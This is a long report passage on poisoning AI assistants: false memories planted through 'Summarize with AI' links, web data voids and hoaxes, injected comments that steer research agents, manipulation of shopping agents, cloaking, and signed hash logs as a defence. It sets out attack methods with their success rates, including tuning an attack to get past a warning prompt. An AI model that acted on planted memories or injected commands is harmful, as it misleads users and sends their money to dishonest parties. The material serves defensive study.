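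They may still be too high, because the companies used ordinary sentences and the researchers used tuned text. A simpler attack, which put the false memory in a fake user review, worked less than 5% of the time on the two GPT models and 62 to 79% of the time on Gemini, Kimi and DeepSeek. On the other hand, the companies' prompts arrived in the user's own input box, where an assistant has good reason to expect the user's real wishes, and neither experiment tested that route.

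Pulipaka and colleagues also tested the public versions of ChatGPT, Claude and Kimi with some texts that had already worked. ChatGPT and Claude each stored the false memory in 24 of 25 cases, and Kimi in 22. Because the texts were chosen for their earlier success, these results don't show how often such texts typically work, but they do show that products in everyday use stored false memories.

### Searching links and reviewing memories

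Microsoft recommends that security teams search for links that open an AI assistant with a prompt containing words such as "remember", "trusted source", "in future conversations" or "cite". It supplies ready-made searches of emails, Teams messages and records of clicks. This takes little extra work, since many companies already keep such logs.

A match in an email shows only that the link reached someone. A click record shows that someone followed the link, but not whether the assistant saved anything. The supplied searches cover at most the past 30 days, although a memory may not matter until months later. The word list works on current prompts because their writers made no attempt to avoid it, but an advertiser can choose other words.

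Many assistants list their stored memories, and checking that list can reveal a planted one however it arrived. Microsoft advises users to delete entries they don't remember creating, and to clear the memory periodically if they have clicked on suspicious links.

Reviewing stored memories should work best for facts about the user. *Utility Under Attack* (Karunanidhi, 2026) gives the example of a false memory that a user has 15 Spotify playlists instead of 20, which the user could correct. A memory that a cloud provider is reliable is harder to judge, because the user may once have thought so. A company's agent may have thousands of entries, many about things that no single employee knows. Microsoft gives no figures on how often people notice planted entries.

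It also suggests asking the assistant to explain a suspicious recommendation and provide references. This may reveal the planted memory, but the same memory could also skew the explanation.

Automatic screening of new memories works better against instructions than against false statements. Karunanidhi, of Quantify Labs, tested the company's own memory product. Its filter caught 83% of indirect prompt injections in one test set, but it caught none of 360 plainly worded false memories because it had no way to check facts such as how many playlists the user had. The false memories made up 1.2% of the store and cut the accuracy of the answers from 85% to 30%.

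A warning in the assistant's standing instructions can also help. Pulipaka and colleagues refined such a warning automatically, and it cut the rate at which the six models stored false memories meant to change conversations to between 0 and 6%. When they tuned the attack against the warning, the rate rose from 6% to 65% for Kimi but stayed at zero for Claude and Gemini, so the warning's effectiveness can depend on the model.

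### Comparing a memory with related ones

Some memories look harmless until a particular situation arises. "Always prioritize urgent-looking emails" is reasonable advice in many offices, but it helps a thief who sends a fake urgent email. *A-MemGuard* (Wei, Yang and colleagues, 2025) therefore checks what each memory would lead the agent to do in the current situation.

The A-MemGuard system retrieves several related memories, normally four, and has a model reason from each one separately. It then compares the results and drops any memory whose reasoning conflicts with the rest. For example, if three memories lead the agent to check the sender of a fake email and one leads it to act on the email at once, the system drops the last one. It also stores the faulty reasoning as a lesson for the agent to consult before later actions.

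The researchers report that A-MemGuard cuts attack success by more than 95%, but that figure measures how often the agent retrieves planted memories, not how often the complete attack succeeds. In an agent that handles health records, A-MemGuard reduced retrieval of planted memories from 100% to about 2% or less, but the complete attack's success rate fell from 100% to only 6 to 36%. In a question-answering test, the complete attack's success rate fell from 28 to 54% without the defense to 18 to 43% with it. The success rate of an attack that planted memories through ordinary conversation fell from about 67% to about 25%.

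The check more than doubled the text the model processed, from about 3,600 tokens to 7,800. It also lowered the health agent's accuracy on ordinary tasks in three of four configurations, in one of them from 83% to 71%, though accuracy on the question-answering test rose in three of four. Retrieving eight memories instead of four cut the attack's success rate in one test from 36% to 4%, presumably because the model then read more genuine memories alongside the planted one. The experiments used GPT-4o-mini and a small Llama model, both now old.

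This method assumes that most of the retrieved memories are genuine. Karamchandani, Nagasubramaniam and colleagues (2026), in *Your Agent's Memories Are Not Its Own*, defeated it by planting false records of completed safety checks that cited one another, until these outnumbered the genuine ones. Their filter checks each record for signs of forged reasoning. It raised no false alarms on 326 genuine records, although a true false-alarm rate of nearly 1% could produce the same result. Deshmukh and Das, in *MemShield*, look for signs of coordination in the memories' metadata, such as who wrote them and when, but a single click on a button leaves no such pattern.

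The comparison also needs more than one record, so *MemForm* (2026), a test of how agents form memories, had to skip it whenever it had only one. An assistant may well have just one memory about a given cloud provider, which would leave no majority to check it against. Torres, Shrestha and Misra (2026) say in *When Agents Remember Too Much* that the method doesn't suit simple facts either, because a stored phone number contains no reasoning to compare.

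### Labelling a memory with its source

A source label records whether a memory came from the user, a colleague's email or a web page, so the agent can trust some memories more than others. Developers can label everything an agent reads this way, but labels are especially important for memories because memories outlast the text they came from.

Torres and colleagues show why the label alone isn't enough. They planted memories by email, for example with a message claiming that a colleague's address had changed. Five memory systems stored about 98% of the planted memories, and the agents acted on about 60%. As a defence, the researchers had a model score every new memory before saving it. In the middle of three levels of strictness, the risk score is

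risk = type × (1 − origin)

The software scores a memory's type as 1.0 for an instruction, 0.5 for a preference and 0.1 for contact details. It scores the memory's origin as 1.0 for the user and 0.2 for an untrusted email. It rejects a memory if the risk is 0.6 or more, or if the memory seems too unreliable or useless to keep.

An instruction in an untrusted email scores 1.0 × 0.8 = 0.8, so the software rejects it. A false address in the same email scores 0.1 × 0.8 = 0.08 and passes the risk test, although it could redirect confidential messages. A preference for some company scores 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.4 and also passes. At the strictest level, the software also checks whether a memory could change the agent's behaviour or contradicts other memories, which should catch more of these harmful memories. Torres and colleagues report that the full defence greatly reduces the attack's success while keeping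 the agent useful.

Another option is to store everything and use the label when ranking memories for retrieval. Karunanidhi's product adds a bonus for trusted sources to the usual score for similarity:

score = (similarity weight × similarity) + (trust weight × trust) + smaller terms

Trust is 0.7 for the user's own conversations and 0 for untrusted sources. The default weights are 0.60 for similarity and 0.15 for trust, so a genuine memory gained 0.15 × 0.7 = 0.105 from its source. The false memories used the wording of the question, which raised their similarity by 0.32 and their score by 0.60 × 0.32 = 0.192. Because this gain was larger, they still ranked first in most cases, and the defence made no measurable difference.

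With weights of 0.45 and 0.35, the genuine memory gained 0.245 and the false one 0.144. Accuracy under attack rose from 30% to 48%. But when the true answers came from untrusted sources, the same weights pushed all of them out of the results, and accuracy fell from 86% to 4% even without an attack. An agent that learns mostly from emails and web pages couldn't work with these weights. Karunanidhi proposes limiting the share of retrieved memories that may come from untrusted sources, but hasn't built or tested this. The findings reflect poorly on the author's own product, which makes them easier to believe.

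### How a summary erases the label

Many memory systems store a model's summary of each session instead of the original text, and the summary may not mention where a statement came from. In an example from *Memory Provenance Laundering in LLM Agents* (Xu, Xiao and colleagues, 2026), a web page contains a suggestion to resume a certain workflow for future monitor setups, and the summary records this as the user's own workflow. When the agent later reads the summary, the web page's suggestion looks like an established habit of the user.

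The researchers had six small open models write such summaries without asking them to track sources. In one set of tests, 96 to 100% of the resulting memories presented outside content as the user's history or as something with similar authority. A filter that reads the summary will have trouble noticing this. *MemLineage* (2026) points out that the agent really did write the summary, and that without provenance information it looks the same as a harmless one.

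The remedy is to store the label outside the text, where the summarising model can't change it, and copy it to every note made from the labelled material. *Securing LLM-Agent Long-Term Memory Against Poisoning* (2026) applies this rule to the agent's own notes and to tool results that repeat untrusted content. MemLineage also signs the labels and records which earlier memories each new memory came from, which would help in finding copies of a planted memory. If a summary mixes sources, Xu and colleagues give each claim the trust level of its least trusted source, so one sentence from a web page doesn't lower the trust level of everything else in the note.

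Their system then checks the label before the agent acts. The agent can use a memory from an outside source to look something up, but it needs the user's recorded confirmation to buy something, send a message or change a password. In their tests, the system blocked every unauthorised high-risk action, and actions the user had confirmed still worked. The result depends on the platform assigning every label correctly, and users have to confirm more of the agent's actions.

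This protects payments much better than advice. An assistant that recommends a cloud provider takes no risky action, so it can use the planted memory freely, and the finance chief then approves the contract in person. The label may also be wrong if the memory came from a "Summarize with AI" button. The button's link put the prompt in the user's input box, so the system would probably record the user as the source unless it also recorded the link.

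## Web pages written to sway AI search and shopping agents

A planted memory affects one user's assistant, but a web page can affect every assistant that finds it.

### How an assistant chooses its pages

An assistant that searches the web turns the user's question into search queries, ranks the pages they return for relevance and credibility, and writes an answer from the few it selects. A planted page must meet the same two conditions as a planted document in a knowledge base. On the web, a page meets the retrieval condition by ranking high in search results (*Assessing Attack Surfaces in Generative Search Engines through Publisher Attributes*, 2026).

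Ranking high in search results is hard for a new page if many established pages answer the same question. But if almost nobody has written about the subject, nearly any page that mentions it can rank high. Researchers call such a gap a data void.

Liu, Hong and colleagues (2026), in *From Public Posts to AI-Search Citations*, put 120 questions to ten AI search services, including ChatGPT, Perplexity and Google's. Each service relied heavily on certain websites, with its 20 most-cited sites supplying 20.5% to 70.8% of its citations. Many of the frequently cited sites let almost anyone publish. Of 22 publishing platforms the researchers tried, 15 made it fairly easy to open an account and post, and 18 put posts online within minutes or without any visible review.

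The researchers then invented a concept that no web page mentioned and posted articles about it. Eight of the ten services cited the articles within seven days. In further tests on little-covered topics, the choice of site mattered more than the number of posts. One article on a favoured site had more effect than 20 on less favoured ones, and 40 posts on a self-hosted WordPress site went uncited for a week. Liu and colleagues tested topics with little competition, and they don't claim that ordinary posts can control the answer to any question.

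### A hot-dog champion and a false report of two deaths

In early 2026, the BBC reporter Thomas Germain published an article on his personal website ranking technology journalists by their skill at eating hot dogs. He put himself first, citing a contest in South Dakota that never took place. Within 24 hours, as he recounts in Scientific American's *The BBC tech journalist who achieved hot dog eating glory*, ChatGPT and Google's AI answers were repeating his ranking as fact.

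Gizmodo's *You Can ‘Hack’ ChatGPT to Become the World’s Best Anything* points out that Google's data showed a flat line for searches on the topic, so nobody had a reason to write a competing page. Germain's personal site did much better than Liu and colleagues' WordPress posts, perhaps because search engines already had a record of it.

Katie Notopoulos, a reporter at Business Insider, tried to take the title by inventing a later contest in Paris, but failed. Germain thinks she failed mainly because several pages mentioned his claim by then, including his own BBC article explaining that it was false. If he is right, articles that debunk a hoax can help it rank.

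Data voids can exist even for famous people. In June 2026, DuckDuckGo's AI search feature, Search Assist, generated an answer falsely stating that Donald Trump and JD Vance had died of rabies. Millions of pages mention Trump, but the only ones about him dying of rabies came from people who had made up the story or repeated it.

Tom's Guide's *DuckDuckGo's AI falsely claimed Donald Trump died of rabies* traces the story to r/poisonai, a Reddit group with about 45,000 subscribers who post absurd claims in the hope that AI systems will repeat them. After a joke there about Vance, a site called WKNA49 published the story as news. Tom's Guide calls WKNA49 an official news channel, but AI Incident Database's *Incident 1644* (2026) describes its article as false. DuckDuckGo's AI answer also cited an unrelated ABC News report. DuckDuckGo fixed the result and said people had "deliberately tricked"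 Search Assist.

A president's death would be on every major news site within minutes, so the lack of other reports was strong evidence that the story was false. An assistant that considers only the pages it has found can't use that evidence.

### The Pravda network and the argument over its influence

Pravda is a network of about 150 pro-Russian websites. According to Axios' *Russian disinformation floods AI chatbots, study finds* (2025), it only republishes material from Russian state media and pro-Kremlin influencers. NewsGuard, a company that tracks misinformation, concluded that the network was aimed more at chatbots than at human readers, as Meduza's *Russian disinformation network flooded training data to manipulate Western AI chatbots* (2025) reports.

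In a March 2025 audit, NewsGuard asked ten chatbots about 15 false claims that the network had spread. The chatbots repeated the claims in about a third of their answers. McKenzie Sadeghi, who co-wrote the audit, attributes this to "LLM grooming", in which someone publishes so much low-quality material that AI systems absorb it. The term covers both training-data poisoning and input poisoning.

A later study, *LLMs grooming or data voids?*, disputes both the figure and the explanation. Its researchers put 13 questions to ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Grok from Britain and Switzerland in April 2025, repeating each to get 416 answers. Only 21 answers (5%) supported a false claim. Thirty-four cited a Pravda site, and only four of those used it to support the claim.

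All 34 citations came from NewsGuard's questions or from narrow questions the researchers had matched to particular Pravda stories. The three questions about widely debunked claims produced none. The researchers therefore blame data voids. They also object that NewsGuard didn't publish all its questions, chose obscure ones, and counted answers as repeating a claim even when they flagged it as disinformation.

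The second study is more open about its methods, and its low figure is probably closer to what most people would encounter. But it is small, and many of its questions were also chosen to match known disinformation. The two explanations also overlap, because flooding the web with pages on an obscure subject is a good way to exploit a data void. Lawfare describes how a story repeated across enough fringe sites can fill the void and end up in AI answers. The study's finding that ordinary questions are fairly safe is therefore little reassurance for people who ask about obscure subjects.

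### A single comment on a popular page

An attacker may be able to post on an existing page instead of creating a new one. In *Deep-Research Agents Can Be Poisoned via User-Generated Content*, Zhang, Triedman and Shmatikov (2026) studied agents that run many searches and write a report with citations. They gave three open-source agents 176 questions on 11 topics, such as cancelling an internet contract or choosing an antivirus program. Sites where anyone can contribute, mostly Reddit, supplied 17 to 23% of the pages retrieved. The same few pages also appeared repeatedly. For one agent, the same YouTube video was in the results for all 11 product-comparison questions it answered.

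The researchers intercepted the search results and added about 13 words to the excerpt from one such page to recommend an invented product or business. They changed nothing on the live web. The agents retrieved that page for 57 to 76% of questions. When they did, 38 to 51% of their reports mentioned the invented name, or 22 to 37% of all reports.

The effect varied by topic. Agents that retrieved the page mentioned an invented roadside-assistance company in 45 to 100% of their reports, but an invented cryptocurrency in at most 30%. Longer text planted at the end of complete Reddit threads worked about as well, although it made up less than 4% of what the agents retrieved.

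All three agents used GPT-4o-mini, an older model, so newer agents may be harder to fool. The researchers couldn't test commercial agents without posting false comments on the real web, so they counted which sites two of those agents cited. Contributor sites made up 12.1% of citations in Google's Gemini Deep Research and 0.4% in OpenAI's Deep Research, which suggests that Google's agent is more exposed.

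After an early version of the paper appeared, moderators of a Reddit group on medical supplements reported that they were already dealing with such posts. The researchers then tested 460 questions about supplements. With one altered page per question, the agent recommended a nonexistent supplement in 10% of its reports.

### What changes a shopping agent's choice

A shopping agent can spend the user's money based on a listing the seller wrote. In *What Is Your AI Agent Buying?*, Allouah, Besbes and colleagues (2025) built a mock online shop to find out which details affect an agent's choice. Each page showed eight products of one kind, such as staplers or toothpaste, in two rows of four, and the agent had to choose a good one for a typical person. The researchers created 500 pages for each of eight kinds of product, randomly changing the positions, prices, ratings, review counts and labels.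 They tested Claude Sonnet 4, GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash.

To separate the effects, they used a standard economic model of choice. Each product k has a score U, and the chance that the agent chooses product j is

exp(Uⱼ) / (exp(U₁) + … + exp(U₈))

For Claude, an "Overall Pick" label added 1.06 to a product's score, which multiplied exp(U) by about 2.89. If Claude would otherwise choose a product 10% of the time, that product has a weight of 10 and the other seven have a combined weight of 90. The label raises the product's weight to 28.9, so its chance of being chosen becomes 28.9 / 118.9, or 24.3%.

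The table shows the same calculation for other changes, always starting from 10%. The row on reviews follows from the researchers' estimates.

| Change to the listing | Claude Sonnet 4 | GPT-4.1 | Gemini 2.5 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Overall Pick" label | 24.3% | 19.9% | 42.6% |
| Rating 0.1 stars higher | 15.4% | 20.3% | 16.0% |
| Twice as many reviews | 12.9% | 15.6% | 13.6% |
| "Sponsored" label | 8.9% | 8.0% | 7.9% |

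The agent saw only the review totals, so it couldn't have told genuine reviews from fake ones, though the experiment didn't test fake reviews directly. A seller who faked enough reviews to gain a tenth of a star could expect sales to rise by at least half. Moving a product from the bottom right corner to the middle of the top row made Claude about five times as likely to choose it, and telling the agents to ignore position hardly reduced the effect.

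Bansal, Hua and colleagues (2025) tested the effect of outright lies in *Magentic Marketplace*, a simulated market built at Microsoft. Customers' agents search for restaurants or building contractors, exchange messages with the businesses' agents, and pay. The researchers altered some businesses' descriptions to include fake awards, invented reviews, scare stories about competitors, or commands to the customers' agents.

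Claude Sonnet 4.5 was almost unaffected. GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash also resisted well, though Gemini was somewhat vulnerable to the most forceful commands. GPT-4o and two small open models, GPT-OSS-20B and Qwen3-4B, did much worse, and commands often led them to send all their payments to the dishonest business. Fake awards and reviews also worked on the two open models. Commands worked better here than in the trading experiments, where false news had far more effect, perhaps because a boastful restaurant description is easy to recognise as advertising.

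Every model had a weakness that a business could exploit without lying. When three identical businesses made offers, the agents accepted the first offer 60 to 100% of the time and almost never the third. A business could gain more by replying quickly than by improving its food or prices. *CAVEAT* (2026), a test of shopping agents on sites whose interests conflict with the user's, also found that some agents stopped searching too early. *Get In, Decide, Prove* (2026) cites research in which manipulative page designs steered agents more readily than they steered people.

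All the models in the two main experiments are more than a year old, and a particular trick may stop working after an update. For example, when Google replaced a preview of Gemini 2.5 Flash with the official release, the model's preference switched from the bottom row to the top. Both sellers and anyone trying to protect buyers would therefore have to keep testing.

### Pages that only agents see

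A website can also show an agent a different page from the one its user would see. AI companies' page-fetching programs usually identify themselves by a name such as ChatGPT-User. The website may still recognise an agent that gives no name, because agents resemble one another more than human visitors do. *A Whole New World* (2025) lists signs such as traces of automation software and forms filled in instantly.

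Spammers have long used cloaking, which means showing a search engine a different page from the one people see. A person who clicked on a search result could notice that the page didn't match its description, but an agent's user normally sees only the agent's answer.

Fetching the page twice, once as an agent and once as an ordinary browser, can reveal the difference. A simple comparison isn't enough, though, because many pages change between any two visits. Chen, Chen and Karray (2026), in *Agent-Targeted Cloaking on the Web*, found that it flagged 7.2% of sites by chance. Their own system, PARALLAX, visits each page as a browser, then under the agents' names, then as a browser again, all within a minute or two. It scores the difference between two versions from 0 to 1 and calculates

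excess = (difference between the agent's page and the closer browser page) − (difference between the two browser pages)

Suppose the two browser pages differ by 0.10 because the headlines rotate. If the agent's page differs from the closer one by 0.12, the excess is 0.02 and is probably insignificant. If it differs by 0.60, the excess is 0.50. A third browser visit at a random moment shows how much excess arises by chance, and the researchers set the alarm threshold so that this visit triggers the alarm on at most 1% of sites. The system also counts added sentences, including hidden ones, since one new sentence may barely change the overall score. In a controlled test, it found 97% of the differences the researchers had planted.

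On the 10,000 most popular sites, a visitor calling itself ChatGPT-User got the same page as a browser 74% of the time, a refusal 21% and a different page 5%. Some differences are harmless, such as a simplified page for software that can't run scripts. Text written only for agents was rare, but Chen and colleagues cite reports from 2026 of sponsored copy and a defamatory biography that sites showed only to AI systems.

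The main weakness of this test is that an outsider can copy an agent's name but not its network address. Some sites evidently check the address, because a real AI company's fetcher received 77% of the pages that sites had denied to the researchers' imitation. A dishonest site could escape an outside audit by showing its altered page only to the AI company's real addresses. The company could detect this by fetching the page from its own address and comparing it with a copy fetched by a browser elsewhere. Neither comparison would detect Germain's article, because everyone received the same version.

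### Where marketing ends and poisoning begins

Companies that write for AI systems call the practice generative engine optimisation, or GEO. Some of it is hard to object to. For example, Allouah and colleagues instructed a model to rewrite one product description in each category to appeal to the shopping agents without inventing features. Three quarters of the rewrites made no statistically significant difference, but the most successful one raised a phone case's share of purchases by 23.6 percentage points.

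If the new description is accurate, it may even help the buyer by giving the agent clearer information. Businesses have also written pages with search engines in mind for decades, and one that refuses to do the same for AI may lose customers to competitors with worse products.

Germain argues that AI answers remove a protection that search results provided. Someone who reads on his website that he is a champion can suspect bias, but an assistant presents the claim in its own words, and few people follow its links. He mentions a study in which, about 44% of the time, ChatGPT answered a request for the best product of some kind by citing a company's own post that ranked itself first. He also found that some AI answers about a medical product relied on a fake study from its maker.

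Liu and colleagues paid a generative engine optimization (GEO) firm $14 to promote an invented research topic. The firm published 13 posts on five platforms within 28 minutes, and an AI search service cited one of them within the hour. A single purchase doesn't show how often such promotion works.

A useful test for telling poisoning from marketing is whether the text depends on the reader not knowing who wrote it. A seller's own product description doesn't, so it counts as marketing. Paid posts that pose as independent opinions count as poisoning even if they are accurate, and so do the "Summarize with AI" buttons that plant memories. Intent doesn't separate the two, because every advertiser wants to change a decision. Accuracy doesn't fully separate them, because a company can rank itself first without stating anything false.

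*Generative Engine Optimization Creates Underexamined Risks* (2026) argues that governance should target disclosure as well as concentration. Disclosure rules would help agents apply this test, but they would put honest companies that comply at a disadvantage. In Allouah and colleagues' experiment, the "Sponsored" label alone made every model less likely to choose a product, which gives sellers a reason to leave it off.

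### Source reputation and independent pages

Google and OpenAI told Germain that they knew about the problem and were working on it. Correcting individual answers, as DuckDuckGo did, works only when someone notices the hoax, and people are much less likely to notice a slightly wrong product recommendation than a false report of a president's death.

A more general defence is to rank sources by reputation. *When Optimization Becomes Manipulation* (2026) has a model sort search results into those it may use, those it may use only as a fallback, and those it must ignore. This should work fairly well against unknown websites, but less well against posts on reputable sites where anyone can open an account, because a site's reputation is weak evidence about a particular contributor. AI search services already favour certain sites, and Liu and colleagues got around that by posting on them.

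An agent could ignore all sites that accept user contributions. When Zhang and colleagues blocked eight of them, one agent's average number of sources per question fell from 12.5 to 10.2, while the quality score of its reports barely changed, from 4.30 to 4.26 out of 5. The researchers still consider this a loss, because their score hardly measures what first-hand accounts add. Their concern is reasonable, since other customers may know better than the company how to cancel its contracts. Blocking also misses other such sites. Filtering by perplexity failed here too.

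Requiring several independent pages to support a claim would probably have stopped the hot-dog ranking on its first day. It would work less reliably against the $14 campaign, which used five platforms, or Pravda's 150 sites, which republish the same material. As with copied news reports, the agent would have to count separate origins instead of web addresses, but paid posts rarely reveal who ordered them.

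The rule also hurts honest new businesses. A restaurant that opened last week may appear only on its own web page, so an assistant that required three sources would never mention it. The assistant could instead recommend the restaurant and say that the information comes only from its owner, so the user can decide how much to trust it. An agent that books and pays on its own would need a stricter rule, because nobody would read the warning before the agent paid.

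## Signed, append-only logs of data changes

A company can record every change to its own data, even though it can't control what strangers publish on the web. In May 2025, security agencies from four countries recommended that organisations using AI keep such a record. The agencies were the US National Security Agency (NSA), Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) and FBI, and the national cyber security agencies of Australia, New Zealand and Britain.

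### What the agencies recommend

*AI Data Security* (2025), joint guidance from the NSA and other agencies, recommends a signed provenance database with an "append-only ledger of data changes". Software can add entries to such a ledger but never edit or remove them. The data's owner signs the original version, and anyone who revises it signs the revision. The agencies expect this to help trace malicious changes to their source and to prevent any single party from manipulating data undetected.

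In *New Best Practices Guide for Securing AI Data Released*, CISA encourages military suppliers, federal agencies and operators of critical infrastructure to follow the guidance, but does not require them to.

Most of the agencies' guidance also concerns training data. They intend the ledger for both training and operating AI systems, but they discuss signatures only for datasets that change the model itself. They call for developers to verify the database's certificate at the start of a training run, and to abort the run and audit the whole database if the check fails. A payment agent that reads an account number and sends money a few seconds later needs much more frequent checks.

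Some training datasets are lists of web links, and someone who buys an expired domain on the list can replace the content there. The agencies say that enough domains to poison a dataset often cost about $1,000, and in one case as little as $60. If the list's compilers also recorded a hash of each item, anyone who downloads the replacement can see that its hash doesn't match the recorded one.

Wikipedia publishes snapshots of its pages at known times. Someone can insert a false edit just before a snapshot, and the official copy will include it. A hash of that copy will still match, because the edit came before anyone computed the hash.

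### From single hashes to a chain

Suppose a company's inventory has four entries, and an agent reorders any item with fewer than 50 in stock.

| Entry | Item | In stock |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Bolts | 900 |
| 2 | Valves | 40 |
| 3 | Pumps | 65 |
| 4 | Filters | 75 |

Someone edits the database file and changes 40 to 400. The agent no longer orders valves, and the factory runs out.

If the company stored a hash of each entry in the same database as the entries, whoever changed an entry could replace its hash too. The company would have to keep the hashes somewhere else, and a table with a million entries would need a million hashes.

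A hash chain reduces this to one. Each new hash covers both the new entry and the hash before it:

hᵢ = H(hᵢ₋₁ ‖ entryᵢ)

H is the hash function, and ‖ joins the two pieces of data end to end. Changing entry 2 changes h₂, and therefore h₃ and h₄. If the company keeps a safe copy of h₄, it can detect a change to any of the four entries.

The safe copy matters most for the newest entry, because no later hash depends on it. *Agent Flight Recorder* (Bindschaedler, Botha and Siebenbrunner, 2026) tested a prototype log of agents' actions by editing or deleting entries at ten positions in a log of 10,000 entries. The chain alone exposed the tampering at every position except the last.

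Chains are also slow to check. To prove that an old entry is still in the log, the operator has to supply everything that came after it. *Efficient Data Structures for Tamper-Evident Logging* (Crosby and Wallach, 2009) estimated that this could take 800 MB for one entry in a log of 80 million, whereas the paper's own design needed about 3 KB.

### A tree of hashes with one root

That design builds on the Merkle tree. Software hashes each entry, then hashes those hashes in pairs, and repeats until one hash, the root, remains. *Verifiable data structures*, from transparency.dev, illustrates this with four records, and the inventory works the same way.

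| Hash | What it covers | Does it change when 40 becomes 400? |
|---|---|---|
| h₁ | Bolts, 900 | No |
| h₂ | Valves, 40 | Yes |
| h₃ | Pumps, 65 | No |
| h₄ | Filters, 75 | No |
| h₁₂ | h₁ and h₂ | Yes |
| h₃₄ | h₃ and h₄ | No |
| Root | h₁₂ and h₃₄ | Yes |

The company signs the original root. To check the valves entry later, software needs only that entry, h₁, h₃₄ and the signed root, not the entries for bolts, pumps or filters. It hashes the valves entry to get h₂, combines that with h₁ to get h₁₂, and combines h₁₂ with h₃₄ to get a root. If the entry contains 400 instead of 40, this root won't match the signed one.

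The two extra hashes, h₁ and h₃₄, form an inclusion proof, also called a membership proof. Each doubling of the table adds one level to the tree and one hash to the proof. Four entries need two hashes because 4 = 2². A million is slightly less than 2²⁰, or 1,048,576, so checking one entry among a million takes about 20 hashes. With the common SHA-256 method, each hash is 32 bytes, so the whole proof is about 640 bytes.

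### Proving that the log has only grown

When 360 valves actually arrive, the software leaves entry 2 unchanged and adds a fifth entry with the new figure, signed by the warehouse clerk. This also changes the root, so an auditor needs a way to tell an honest addition from a change to an earlier entry.

Suppose the log grows from four entries to seven. The old tree becomes the left half of the new one, so the new root is computed by hashing the old root together with one other hash, which covers entries 5 to 7. The operator sends that other hash to the auditor, who combines it with the old root and checks that the result is the new root. If the operator had secretly changed entry 2, the left half of the new tree would no longer match the old root, and the operator couldn't feasibly find a hash that passed the check.

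Most logs don't divide so neatly, but the proof is still short. Under the formula in *Certificate Transparency Version 2.0*, by Laurie, Messeri and Stradling, such a proof for a log of a million entries needs at most 21 hashes.

Crosby and Wallach designed their log for an untrusted operator. Auditors keep the signed roots they have seen and demand proofs that particular entries are present and that each new root extends the earlier ones. The operator can still destroy or alter the log, but can't hide this from an auditor who requests these proofs.

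Certificate Transparency uses essentially the same tree. A certificate is a file, signed by a company called a certificate authority, that lets a browser check that it has reached the real owner of a web address. In 2011, hackers broke into DigiNotar, a Dutch authority, and used its keys to issue hundreds of false certificates. Certificate Transparency was the response. Authorities now enter the certificates they issue in public logs, where the owners of web addresses can look for any they didn't request. According to *Right to History* (2026), the system protects billions of certificates.

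Browsers give certificate authorities a strong reason to log their certificates, since many reject a certificate without proof that at least two logs have accepted it. *CAs are issuing broken certificates again*, written by a website operator, identifies 16 authorities that had mishandled a change in the logging system within one week. Some or all major browsers rejected the resulting certificates. Few company databases create a similar incentive, because the programs that read them accept a row whether or not it appears in a log.

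### What an agent's software must check

For a log to prevent a bad decision, the agent's software has to check the data before the agent acts:

1. It fetches the row, its inclusion proof and the latest signed root.
2. It checks the signature on the root, using a public key that it didn't get from the database.
3. It checks that the root is recent.
4. It recomputes the root from the row and the proof.
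5. It passes the row to the model only if everything matches. Otherwise it stops the task and alerts a person.

As with the investment agents described earlier, the software should make this last decision, not the model. In *MemLineage*, for example, the software checks the signature and inclusion proof of each agent memory it retrieves, and drops any that fail before the model can read them.

The third step is necessary because old entries stay in the log. After the delivery, the entry with 40 valves is out of date but still has a valid inclusion proof. An attacker who controls the connection to the database could send that entry to the agent and cause an unnecessary order. To prove that a figure is current, the company also needs a tree that contains only the latest value for each item, with a new signed root after every change. Google describes how to build such a structure, which it calls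 a verifiable map, from a log. Some checks on these structures require downloading the whole dataset, which Google expects a few dedicated auditors to do.

An inclusion proof also can't show that a search returned the right passages. A dishonest search server could leave out the one document with the correct travel policy and return nine other genuine documents. *V3DB* (2026) describes a database that can prove, when challenged, that its results are what the agreed search method would find in a published snapshot of the store. Checking a proof takes milliseconds, but producing one takes much more work.

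Checking the rows also doesn't verify totals calculated from them. In ToxicBench, the tables were correct but the totals were false, so the agent's software would also have had to redo the sum to expose the error.

### Recording what each decision used

Suppose the company finds the altered valves row on Thursday. It now has to work out which of the agent's decisions relied on that row, but it can't do so from the log of data changes, which doesn't record who read what. Trading agents have the same problem, as the missing decision records in published studies show.

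The agent's software can remedy this by storing, with every decision, a hash of each piece of data the agent read. The company can then compute the hash of the false row and search the stored hashes for it. It might find that the agent skipped a valve order on Monday and promised a customer 200 valves on Tuesday.

These records can also reveal tampering that the attacker has since undone. If someone changes 40 to 400 on Monday and back to 40 on Wednesday, a check of the table on Thursday will find nothing wrong, but the agent's record for Monday will contain the hash of a row that never appeared in the log. Comparing the agent's records with the log would also expose a row that someone altered on its way from the database to the agent.

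For this to work, the same data must always produce the same hash. An extra space or a different order of fields would change it, so Bindschaedler and colleagues store records in a format that allows only one way to write the same content. Their system saves the action the agent proposed, the rules the software applied, any human approval, the command that ran and what it changed. It also saves hashes of the sources the agent retrieved, the software versions, and which other agent, if any, requested the action. The system omits the model's written reasoning, partly for privacy and partly because some model providers may forbid customers to log it.

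To test whether such records help an investigator, the researchers planted failures in synthetic logs and searched for them. Searching a plain text log for one safety check returned 79 matches, only one of which was correct. Searching the structured records returned only the correct one. In a simulated prompt injection, structured searches also identified, without errors, the poisoned document and the actions that followed from it. The comparison somewhat overstates the new system's advantage, because the researchers chose the questions and a professional monitoring product would have done better than plain text.

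A hash can confirm what the agent read but can't reproduce it, so the company must also keep the old versions of its data. The recorder covers only actions that pass through it. If an agent can send a payment another way, the log will omit that payment but still look complete.

### Costs and current products

Bindschaedler and colleagues found that recording one event typically took about 48 microseconds and 512 bytes, compared with 20 microseconds and 272 bytes for a plain log. Every hundredth event took about 30 milliseconds, because the software then built a tree and signed its root. *Right to History* reports 0.7 to 1.3 milliseconds per action for a different prototype. An agent usually waits seconds for its language model, so nobody would notice either delay.

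Protecting everything on a busy disk slows it down far more. *Efficient Storage Integrity in Adversarial Settings* (2025) reports that an encrypted disk with a Merkle tree read and wrote data 67% more slowly than one without, and nearly 80% more slowly when the software handled larger blocks. It therefore makes sense to first protect the records that could do the most damage if altered, such as bank account numbers and payment limits.

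Companies can already buy part of this. Microsoft's *Ledger overview* describes a feature of its SQL Server and Azure SQL databases that hashes every changed row, combines the hashes into trees and chains the roots. It keeps the old version of each row in a separate table and works with existing programs unchanged. The database can send its latest hash, called a digest, to storage that nobody can overwrite. It verifies the data by recomputing the hashes from its current tables and comparing them with the stored digests. This verification suits a nightly check better than a check before every payment, so an agent could still act on a false row between checks.

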